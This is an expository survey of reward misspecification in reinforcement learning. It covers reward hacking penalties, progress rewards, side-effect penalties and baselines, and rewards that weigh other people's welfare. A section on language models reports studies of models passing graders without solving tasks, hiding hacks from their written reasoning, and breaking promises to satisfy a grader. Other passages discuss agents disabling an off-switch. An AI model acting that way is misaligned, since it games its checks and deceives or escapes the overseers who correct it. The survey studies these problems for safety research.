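In this example, copying the porter also scores higher than any other mixture of routes on occupied days. The penalty therefore prevents the hacking, but the robot still blocks one corridor in 20, as the porter does. Always going round people would raise the intended reward from 4.8 to 5 but lower the task reward from 5.1 to 5, so this method would never choose that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that their objective gives a lower bound on the change in intended reward, as long as the agent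 only does things that the base policy sometimes does. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee any improvement.

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback already use a penalty of this kind, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It differs from Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty in two ways. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, so behaviour that becomes a thousand times more common contributes only about 7, compared with 1,000 under χ². The usual penalty also compares only the actions the agent takes in each situation, not how often it ends up in each situation. In the insulin simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked very similar to the base policy by this measure, but over time those small differences took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

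Laidlaw and colleagues compared the intended reward under different penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
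| Trained on the intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

With the χ² penalty, the agents closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the intended reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in the epidemic. For the chatbot, the "intended" reward was itself a larger learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent could hack that model too. They also reported each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the intended reward, but a real designer would not have that reward to measure against.

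Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but plan for the worst case. They consider every possible reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, find the one under which the agent's policy does worst, and train the agent to do as well as possible on that one. The worst-case change in the intended reward, in standard deviations, is

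r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²)

where P is how far the agent's average proxy reward lies above the base policy's, also in standard deviations. For the robot that always takes the direct route, this formula gives a loss of 1.8 points per trip, exactly the fall from 4.8 to 3. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound allows a loss of up to 2.8. The newer bound is exact here because there are only three kinds of trip, which leaves very few rewards that fit the correlation.

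In experiments on the same five settings, Liu and colleagues' agents did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and about as well on the actual intended reward. The main benefit is therefore protection if the designer has misjudged the intended reward. Liu and colleagues chose the value of r that gave the best worst-case result, without looking at the intended reward.

No correlation constrains the reward for behaviour that the base policy never produces, so the worst case there is still unlimited. Liu and colleagues excluded episodes containing such behaviour from their worst-case scores and reported separately how often they occurred. Part of the problem was how the earlier method estimated the ratios, which used a second network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. Training this network more thoroughly made the earlier method's agents enter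 unfamiliar situations much less often.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This version outputs the worst-case weights, so a designer can see which features leave the policy most exposed. It gave less protection when the intended reward included features that were missing during training, as would happen if a designer hadn't thought of the worker in the corridor.

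### A small reward for getting close

Rewarding progress towards a goal can be disastrous even when the reward is tiny. The robot in the previous section could collect points by pacing back and forth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) works out how small such a reward can be and still ruin the result, and explains why reward functions learned from people's choices tend to include one.

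Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states, which fit a delivery robot. The robot waits for a parcel, stands at the recipient's door with it, and then delivers it and goes back to waiting. At each step while it waits, it has a 1 in 100 chance of getting a parcel to the door. At the door, it can hand over the parcel or stay where it is. The intended reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for each step at the door, where the robot is in the way, and 10 for a delivery. Because the job never ends, they judge a policy by its average reward per step.

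Suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot and gives it 0.5 for being at the door instead of −1. A full round takes 102 steps on average, so the two policies compare as follows:

| Average per step | Deliver every parcel | Stay at the door forever |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 9 / 102 ≈ 0.09 | −1 |
| Proxy reward | 10.5 / 102 ≈ 0.10 | 0.5 |

The robot stays at the door forever, which is the worst policy available. The door pays only a twentieth as much as a delivery, but the robot can collect that payment at every step, while each delivery means another long wait. If a delivery is worth M and the chance of leaving the waiting state is ε, staying pays better whenever the reward at the door is above

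ε·M / (1 + ε)

Here that is about 0.1, or 1% of the reward for a delivery. If parcels came more often than about once every 19 steps, the robot would deliver them even with a reward of 0.5 for standing at the door. A designer who tested the robot on a busy day might therefore see nothing wrong. The safe shaping formula from the previous section avoids the problem because, without discounting, it adds nothing when the robot stands still.

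A designer writing the reward by hand could leave out any reward for reaching the door, but this is harder when a program learns the reward from human choices. A person comparing two short clips might prefer one in which the robot reaches the door with a parcel to one in which it is still waiting, because a delivery will probably follow. The standard learning method assumes that people judge only what they see in the clip, so the learned reward favours being at the door whether or not a delivery follows.

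Marklund and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method can learn each state's value instead of its reward. Value includes everything the person expects to happen later. In the robot example, if waiting counts as 0, the learned reward is about 8.8 at the door and about 9.9 for a delivery, even though the intended reward at the door is −1. Longer clips show more of the actual rewards, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value. With these numbers, a mixture with about 11% value is enough to keep the robot at the door.

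Marklund and colleagues also proved, for this three-state example only, that mixing even a little value into the reward can lead to the worst policy. They say their definition of such mixtures is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the steps leading to them are easy to repeat. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually increase the time. An AI that learned its reward from choices between therapy transcripts might keep asking for one-minute efforts, because a cured patient would leave and bring no more reward.

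### Reward hacking in language models

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores the result. A model can earn a high score by solving the problem or by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the grader's tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions the shortcut, which can help developers catch it.

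Penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut may not stop a model from taking it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

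In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible in training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The penalty was itself a proxy because it measured talk about shortcuts rather than the shortcuts themselves, and the model learned to avoid it by not mentioning them.

The KL penalty, which keeps a model's text close to its earlier text, can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found consistent reward hacking across a range of open models and settings. With a KL penalty, the model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty therefore does not guarantee that a model will stop hacking, and it may make the hacking harder to notice.

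Written reasoning can mislead, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured behaviour instead in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They wanted to know how much a model's actions depend on what it has learned about its grader, which they call reward-seeking. This is hard to see in ordinary tests because a model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

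Højmark and colleagues separated the two by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They put the information in training documents because a model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test.

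They applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Share of promises broken | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents discuss honesty so much that they may have made both copies more honest, but that can't easily explain the gap. Across 14 programming tests about harmless coding style choices, the late versions also favoured the grader over users or developers more than the early versions did. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training.

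Learning to hack rewards makes a model respond more strongly to information about its grader. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. Documents about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the hacking version's by 86.

The o3 results come from unfinished versions without safety training, so they don't show how often the models people use behave this way. They are still relevant to a common remedy, adding training cases where the proxy and the intended reward disagree. If the grader scores those cases correctly, a model that follows the grader will also pass them, so they provide no training signal to change it. In the delivery example, a penalty for blocking corridors might teach a robot that follows the grader to keep them clear only where it has learned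 that a grader checks.

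## Penalties for side effects

A designer can penalise a specific side effect, such as blocking a corridor, only after thinking of it, and nobody can list every change that a robot ought to avoid making. Side-effect penalties are meant to work without such a list. The agent loses points for changes to the world in general, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty for the changes that the task needs.

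To measure a side effect, the designer chooses a baseline, which is the state of the world that counts as undisturbed, and a deviation measure d, which gives a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline. In the general form set out by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the reward for each step is

r(s, a) − w·d(actual state, baseline state)

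where w is the weight of the penalty. The designer could forbid irreversible changes outright, but then an agent could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, a large task reward can outweigh the broken eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase are too small a gain to outweigh the broken vase.

These penalties are based on the assumption that change is usually bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that this is because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

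In the delivery example, suppose blocking the corridor counts as one unit of change and the detour counts as none. The direct route then returns 6 − w and the detour returns 4, so the robot takes the detour when w exceeds 2.

The same penalty can also leave the worker worse off. Suppose a fallen box is blocking the corridor, and the robot would push it aside if it took the direct route. Without a penalty, the robot takes that route because it is shorter, and clears the corridor for the worker along the way. If moving the box also counts as one unit and w is 3, the direct route returns only 3, so the robot takes the detour and leaves the box where it is. The penalty depends on how much the robot changes its surroundings, regardless of whom the change helps. Rewards that include other people's welfare are meant to correct this.

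### What counts as a change

The simplest deviation measure is whether the agent could still return the world to the baseline. If it can't, the penalty is at its maximum, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. An agent whose task requires one irreversible change then has no reason to avoid others.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this. Let R(x, y) be the highest average value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. R is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks as y gets further away, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

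d = average of max(R(baseline, y) − R(actual, y), 0)

Suppose a laundry trolley is in the robot's way, and the robot can push it but not pull it. Pushing the trolley into a corner takes two fewer steps than pushing it along the corridor, but the robot can never get it out. In the corridor, the robot can still move the trolley, though not back to exactly where it was. If the robot could originally have reached ten arrangements of the floor, the corner might rule out four of them and the corridor only one. Ignoring discounting, the deviations are 0.4 and 0.1. If the penalty applies once, any weight above about 6.7 makes the robot choose the corridor. Under the simplest measure, both deviations are 1, so no weight would make it choose the corridor.

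Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then acted as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

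penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

reward = r(s, a) − w·penalty / scale

Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if it waits and 10, 3 and 6 if it shoves the trolley. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the robot loses a quarter of w. Random goals can be useful because different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, five random reward functions were enough.

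Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent to accept being switched off so that its designers could correct it. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost every goal better than one that is about to shut down, and a measure that counts only losses would not include this gain. However, Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

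The future-tasks method, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. It adds a reward for keeping later tasks possible:

auxiliary reward = w·D(s)·(sum over i of F(i)·Vᵢ(s))

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, and every task has the same probability, F(i). Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

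In this basic form, the reward also encourages the agent to preserve things that would have disappeared anyway. If somebody is eating lunch, the agent has a reason to take the food away, because no later task can involve it once it is eaten. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. A future task now counts only once both agents have reached its goal, so the exponent in γᴺ becomes the larger of the two agents' step counts.

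Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent would need 5 steps to return the trolley to its ward. That goal is worth 0.59. If the real robot has pushed the trolley further away and needs 8 steps, the goal is worth only 0.43, a loss of 0.16. If the robot needs 3 steps, the goal is still worth 0.59, so the robot gets no extra reward for being closer than the reference agent. Relative reachability would also subtract 0.16 in the 8-step case. In a world without chance, the two methods create the same incentives, and Krakovna and colleagues proved that the version with the reference agent gives the robot no reason to interfere.

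Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the person on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself when the person leaves it standing. To judge the agent's actions correctly, the designer would need to know what would have happened on each occasion if the agent had not acted. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to determine this outside a simulation.

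As Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out, these methods measure only the agent's own future abilities. A robot that blocks the corridor for a minute and drives on can still do everything it could do before. Relative reachability without discounting would not penalize the robot unless the state recorded the worker's lost minute. The figure of one unit for blocking the corridor therefore assumes a measure that includes the effect on the worker. A later approach measures people's options directly.

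### Choosing a baseline

A penalty can also cause new problems if the designer compares the world with the wrong thing.

| Baseline | Comparison | Fault it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes by others |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes a useful result |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent has no reason to correct delayed harm |

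A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline counts every irreversible change against the agent, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. When the penalty measured relative reachability or attainable utility from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

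The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates a bad incentive when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 17 steps remain, the agent loses 17 points by keeping the vase safe. If it puts the vase back on the belt, where it soon breaks, it loses only a few points and keeps the 50. Researchers call this offsetting. A delivery robot that kept running after a delivery could likewise collect its 10 points and then take the parcel back.

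Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline, which penalizes an agent for each action only once, when it takes that action, so that it can't reduce the penalty by undoing the result later. But an agent that drops a vase from a tall building would get no penalty when the vase lands, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The agent then gets the penalty for the broken vase when it lets go of it.

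This remedy still fails if the agent could prevent the harm after acting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but would not remove the penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

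Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an earlier effect, but only the second defeats the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018, but in 2020 they recommended running the inaction baseline from the start of the episode and using the task reward to protect useful results, for example by rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact.

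Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to using a reward to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent it may also make the agent ignore other harm after the task is done. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. An agent that keeps earning points after it finishes also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

Another objection is that doing nothing may be a poor standard for judging side effects. On a motorway, a self-driving car that does nothing will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that a baseline needs to show only what would happen by default, since the agent is not to blame for harm it did not cause. That answers the objection for a robot that finds a vase already falling, but it works less well for the car. In their 2018 example, a car on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering at any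 moment. Coffee inside the car would spill in that crash anyway, so spilling it while driving adds nothing to the penalty.

### Results in small grid worlds

Researchers developed these methods between 2018 and 2020, mostly in simulated grids small enough for a computer to work out the best policy. Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five such worlds, and a design passed if its agent achieved the best available outcome. In the off-switch test, this meant leaving the switch alone, even though the agent then could not finish its task.

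| Design | Leaves crate out of corner | Avoids walking person | Leaves off-switch alone | Keeps rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
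| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all with a stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses. Consistent with this, Krakovna and colleagues found that both relative reachability and attainable utility did well with the stepwise baseline in the sushi and vase worlds, and in a third world where a box could get stuck in a corner. In these tests, the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between the two measures.

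The agent that passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests had a perfect model of its world and could plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time and so missed most of the delayed effect.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-tasks method on puzzles where an agent collects coins and can get boxes permanently stuck. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state got every box stuck, because collecting a coin already made that return impossible. The exact future-tasks method caused no side effects with two boxes, but ran out of memory with three. A small neural network that approximated the calculation could handle three boxes but was less reliable, averaging about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

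### How large should the penalty be?

If the weight is too low, the agent causes side effects, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' worlds, an agent with a weight above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it gave the agent 1 point but ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals and received a penalty equal to the full weight.

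There may be no good penalty weight when small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Lindner and colleagues give the example of the weather, which a robot alters slightly just by moving around. A measure that counts every difference would penalise all movement heavily, and lowering the weight enough to let the robot move might also let it cause real harm. An agent better at predicting consequences would have more trouble, because it would foresee more differences. Describing the world in less detail helps somewhat, but large effects such as changes in the weather remain visible.

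Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found a related problem when training language-model agents with penalties for breaking specific rules. These penalties are based on actions and do not measure change. Agents trained with the penalty alone ended up completing no tasks in any training run. In a test with computer commands, combining the penalty with a task reward cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. Task success was only around 10%, with or without the penalty.

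In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the best score on the intended reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues later did. In 2020 they used the highest weight that still let the agent do its task, which a designer can find without knowing the intended reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the weight during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after safe actions, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a chosen target.

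A penalty can also cover harm to particular people instead of change in general. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that penalising language-model agents for harm to absent teams cut harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while favours overall fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### Learning which side effects people mind

A designer can ask people which changes bother them instead of assuming that all change is bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that collects feedback on its side effects, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each situation, and replans using those predictions.

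Their agent puts the task first instead of adding the penalty to the task reward. It then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more expected task reward than the user is willing to give up, an amount called the slack. To find the smallest slack that avoids side effects completely, the method removes every action that causes one and calculates how much task reward the agent loses. The delivery robot's best return is 6, or 4 if it is not allowed to block the corridor, so it needs a slack of 2 to avoid blocking it.

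With slack, the designer doesn't have to convert the worker's lost time into robot steps. But if the slack is only 1, the robot blocks the corridor no matter how much harm this does. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, and say that the order of priorities may have to change when safety is at stake.

They compared several ways of getting the feedback:

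| Feedback | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A person gives exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | People find exact numbers hard to give |
| A person approves or rejects randomly chosen actions | The agent can't tell mild harm from severe harm |
| A person watches and corrects the agent | Someone has to watch constantly |
| A person demonstrates the task | The agent learns nothing about situations not shown |
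| The agent experiments in a simulator | The designer has to specify the penalties |

The tests used two simulated tasks, pushing a box without dirtying a rug and driving without splashing pedestrians. The agent needed the fewest samples when it learned from corrections. Exact penalties and strict approval, which rejects every harmful action, reduced side effects substantially with 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable even when the agent had more of them. The agent assumed that any departure from the demonstration was harmful, though a person might have found several actions acceptable.

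Feedback also helped less when the agent's description of the world left out the cause of the harm. In one test, the box-pushing agent's description recorded whether it was pushing the box but not whether it was on the rug, so the same action seemed sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless. A delivery robot that cannot detect people would have the same difficulty learning from a worker's complaints.

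### Changing the surroundings

Sometimes it is easier to alter the building than the robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping. The agent shows a person some examples of how it would do the task. The person estimates the harm and picks the change to the surroundings with the highest value of

harm before − harm after − cost of the change

The agent then plans again, and the person keeps the change only if the agent causes less harm and can still do its task within the slack. Suppose a passing bay in the corridor would reduce the worker's loss from 6 to 1 and cost the equivalent of 2 per trip. Its net benefit would be 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 per trip. The robot could keep using the direct route without needing to learn anything about the worker.

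In the box-pushing simulation, the possible changes to the environment included moving a vase and putting a protective sheet over the rug. After seeing at most five examples of the agent's behaviour, the simulated designer found a change that prevented the side effects without affecting how the agent did its task. Changing the environment can work even when the agent has no harmless route, as when a rug covers the whole floor. In a driving simulation, trying every available change prevented all the side effects after ten examples, but trying only four changes did not.

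The method requires someone who controls the surroundings and can predict how the agent will respond. It also ignores effects on other robots and on later tasks. The result depends heavily on which drawbacks the designer counts. In the box-pushing simulation, one available change was to block off the area around the rug and vase. In the delivery example, closing the corridor to the worker would also stop the robot from blocking the worker there, and the formula would favour this unless the designer counted the worker's longer walk.

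## Counting other people's welfare in the reward

Side-effect penalties gave the delivery robot a reason to leave a fallen box in the corridor, even though moving it would have helped the worker. A designer can avoid this by adding a share, a, of the worker's gain or loss to the robot's reward. The direct route then returns 6 − 6a, because it blocks the corridor and the worker loses 6, while the detour still returns 4. The robot takes the detour when a is above 1/3. On a day when the direct route would clear the box and the worker would gain 3, that route returns 6 + 3a, so the robot takes it and helps the worker.

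*Be Considerate*, by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, calls *a* the caring coefficient and applies it mainly to what happens after an agent finishes. The paper counts a side effect as negative only if it harms other people's future wellbeing or their ability to act.

### Rewarding the state an agent leaves behind

The method has one learning agent. Other people act after it finishes and follow fixed habits. The designer gives the agent a list of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each, where V(s′) is another person's expected return. The list might hold one function for each of several people or several guesses about one person, so the designer doesn't have to know how many people there are.

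The agent's reward for a step is then

α₁·r(s, a, s′) if the agent has not finished

α₁·r(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·F(s′) if it finishes in state s′

where F combines the value functions into one number. With α₁ = 1, α₂ is the share called a above. Setting α₂ to 0 gives back the original reward, and setting α₁ to 0 makes the agent ignore its own task.

There are several ways to define F:

- **Average:** the sum of P(V)·V(s′).
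- **Worst case:** the smallest V(s′) among the functions with any probability at all.
- **No worse than the start:** the sum of P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. Losses count, but gains don't.

These can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot borrows a trolley that a nurse and a cleaner also use, and each is equally likely to need it next. The table shows what each of them could expect if the robot left the trolley in each of three places.

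| Where the trolley ends up | Nurse | Cleaner | Average | Worst case | No worse than the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot found it | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | **5** |
| By the nurse's ward | 14 | 1 | **7.5** | 1 | 4.5 |
| By the cleaner's cupboard | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 3 |

Each definition leads to a different place, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation where six agents share a doll. With the average, the first agent put the doll near most of the agents. With the worst case, it put the doll where the agent furthest from the doll had the shortest possible walk. With the third definition, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent. With no added term, it walked off with the doll.

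The 2021 version of the paper also suggests rewarding the agent according to how the worst-off person would fare. This worst-off form averages over the agent's uncertainty about each person, multiplies each average by that person's caring coefficient, and takes the smallest result. It differs from the worst case when the agent is unsure about someone. If the cleaner's 4 is really a 90% chance of 5 and a 10% chance of −5, the worst-off form uses the average, 4, while the worst case uses −5. When returns are positive, raising someone's coefficient has the odd effect of making them less likely to count as worst off.

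The term at the end accounts for a robot parking in the corridor after a delivery, but not for any delay the robot causes on the way. When people act at the same time as the agent, the 2021 version adds a share of their reward at every step, as in the 6 − 6a calculation.

### An incentive never to finish

If an agent's reward counts other people's returns only when the agent finishes, and those returns are negative, the agent may do better by never finishing. Negative returns are common in these simulations because everyone loses a point per step, so anyone with work left to do tends to have one.

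Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot is one step from the recipient's door. Delivering the parcel earns 10 − 1 = 9 points plus 0.9·a·V. Driving around forever loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. The robot will therefore never deliver if a·V is below about −21.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that, with the average form, the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. An agent that might never finish would then expect an infinite loss, which is worse than any finite loss. The robot's +10 for a delivery breaks the second condition as written, but the argument still works because the robot earns it only once, at the end. Discounting is a bigger problem because it makes the loss from endless delay finite.

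### Kitchens and factories

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the average form in a simulated shared kitchen. They compared it with an ordinary reward and with a version of the future-tasks method, in which the agent imagines doing the next person's task itself. Each cell gives the extra steps for the agent, then for the next person.

| What the next person needs | Ordinary reward | Agent imagines doing the task itself | Next person's own value function |
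|---|---|---|---|
| A closed fridge | 0, can't finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A kitchen free of peanut traces | 0, can't finish | 1, can't finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt within reach | 0, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| A hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

An agent that has no allergies and imagines cooking next will wipe the kitchen but not disinfect it. A tall agent will put the salt on a high shelf, where a shorter person needs an extra step to get it. In the last row, the agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next person two steps.

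Their other main test was Craft-World, the simulated factory with only one key. When two agents work there in turn, a small caring coefficient is enough to make the first agent put the key back. At higher values, the first agent also carries wood to the factory for the second. It loses an extra 12 points by doing so, and the two agents' average reward falls.

The 2021 version gives exact figures for two agents working at the same time, without the option of carrying extra materials.

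| Caring coefficient | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. If the first agent lets the second use the key first, it loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so it does this only when the coefficient is above 1.

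When the coefficient on the other agent's reward is 1, the agent maximises the two agents' combined reward. Above 1, it will give up more than one point of its own reward to save the other agent one point, which can lower their combined reward.

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent had the next person's exact value function. The results therefore show how the method works with a correct estimate, but a designer in a real building would first have to get one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest using observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but say they have not tried to solve this problem.

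### Imagining or inferring what others want

An agent can estimate other people's welfare by imagining itself in their place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, train one network to learn Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect for itself after taking action a. After each step, the agent constructs an imaginary state in which it has swapped places with the other party, and uses the same network to judge how good that would be. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns from a weighted average of the two:

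β·(r + γ·max Q(s′, ·)) + (1 − β)·γ·max Q(swapped s′, ·)

Here β is the agent's selfishness. At β = 1, the agent ignores everyone else.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for every step it survived. This reward did not directly discourage harming the cat, and harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often but took longer to learn how to survive.

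In another test, a robot and a human collected batteries. The first battery was worth 1 point to its collector, and each later one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. They split the batteries most equally when β was 0.5. When β was 0.25, the robot collected fewer than the human.

Having an agent imagine itself in the other party's place works only as far as the other party resembles the agent. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. A delivery robot that imagined being the worker would notice the lost time, since it also loses points for delay, but it wouldn't know that the worker was hurrying to an emergency. The researchers also programmed the swap of places by hand, let the robot use the cat's position even when the cat was out of view, and considered only one other party at a time.

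Another approach is to infer the other agent's goal from its movements. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) start by treating every goal as equally likely, then raise the probability of goals that would explain what the other agent does. They add an agent's estimate of the other's reward to its own reward to make it cooperate, and subtract the estimate to make it obstruct the other. Their "Social MDPs" (Markov decision processes) also cover competition, coercion and exchange.

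Tejwani and colleagues made 72 short videos of two simulated robots pushing objects around a grid, and 12 people judged what kind of interaction each one showed.

| | Identified the interaction | Identified the robot's physical goal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 97% |
| Social MDP | 73% | 83% |
| Inverse planning, an earlier method | 46% | 78% |

The model recognised interactions much better than the earlier method, but it still misidentified the physical goal about one time in six. An agent with that error rate would sometimes help with something nobody wanted. The study measured whether behaviour looked helpful, not whether the other party ended up better off.

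### Comparing rewards

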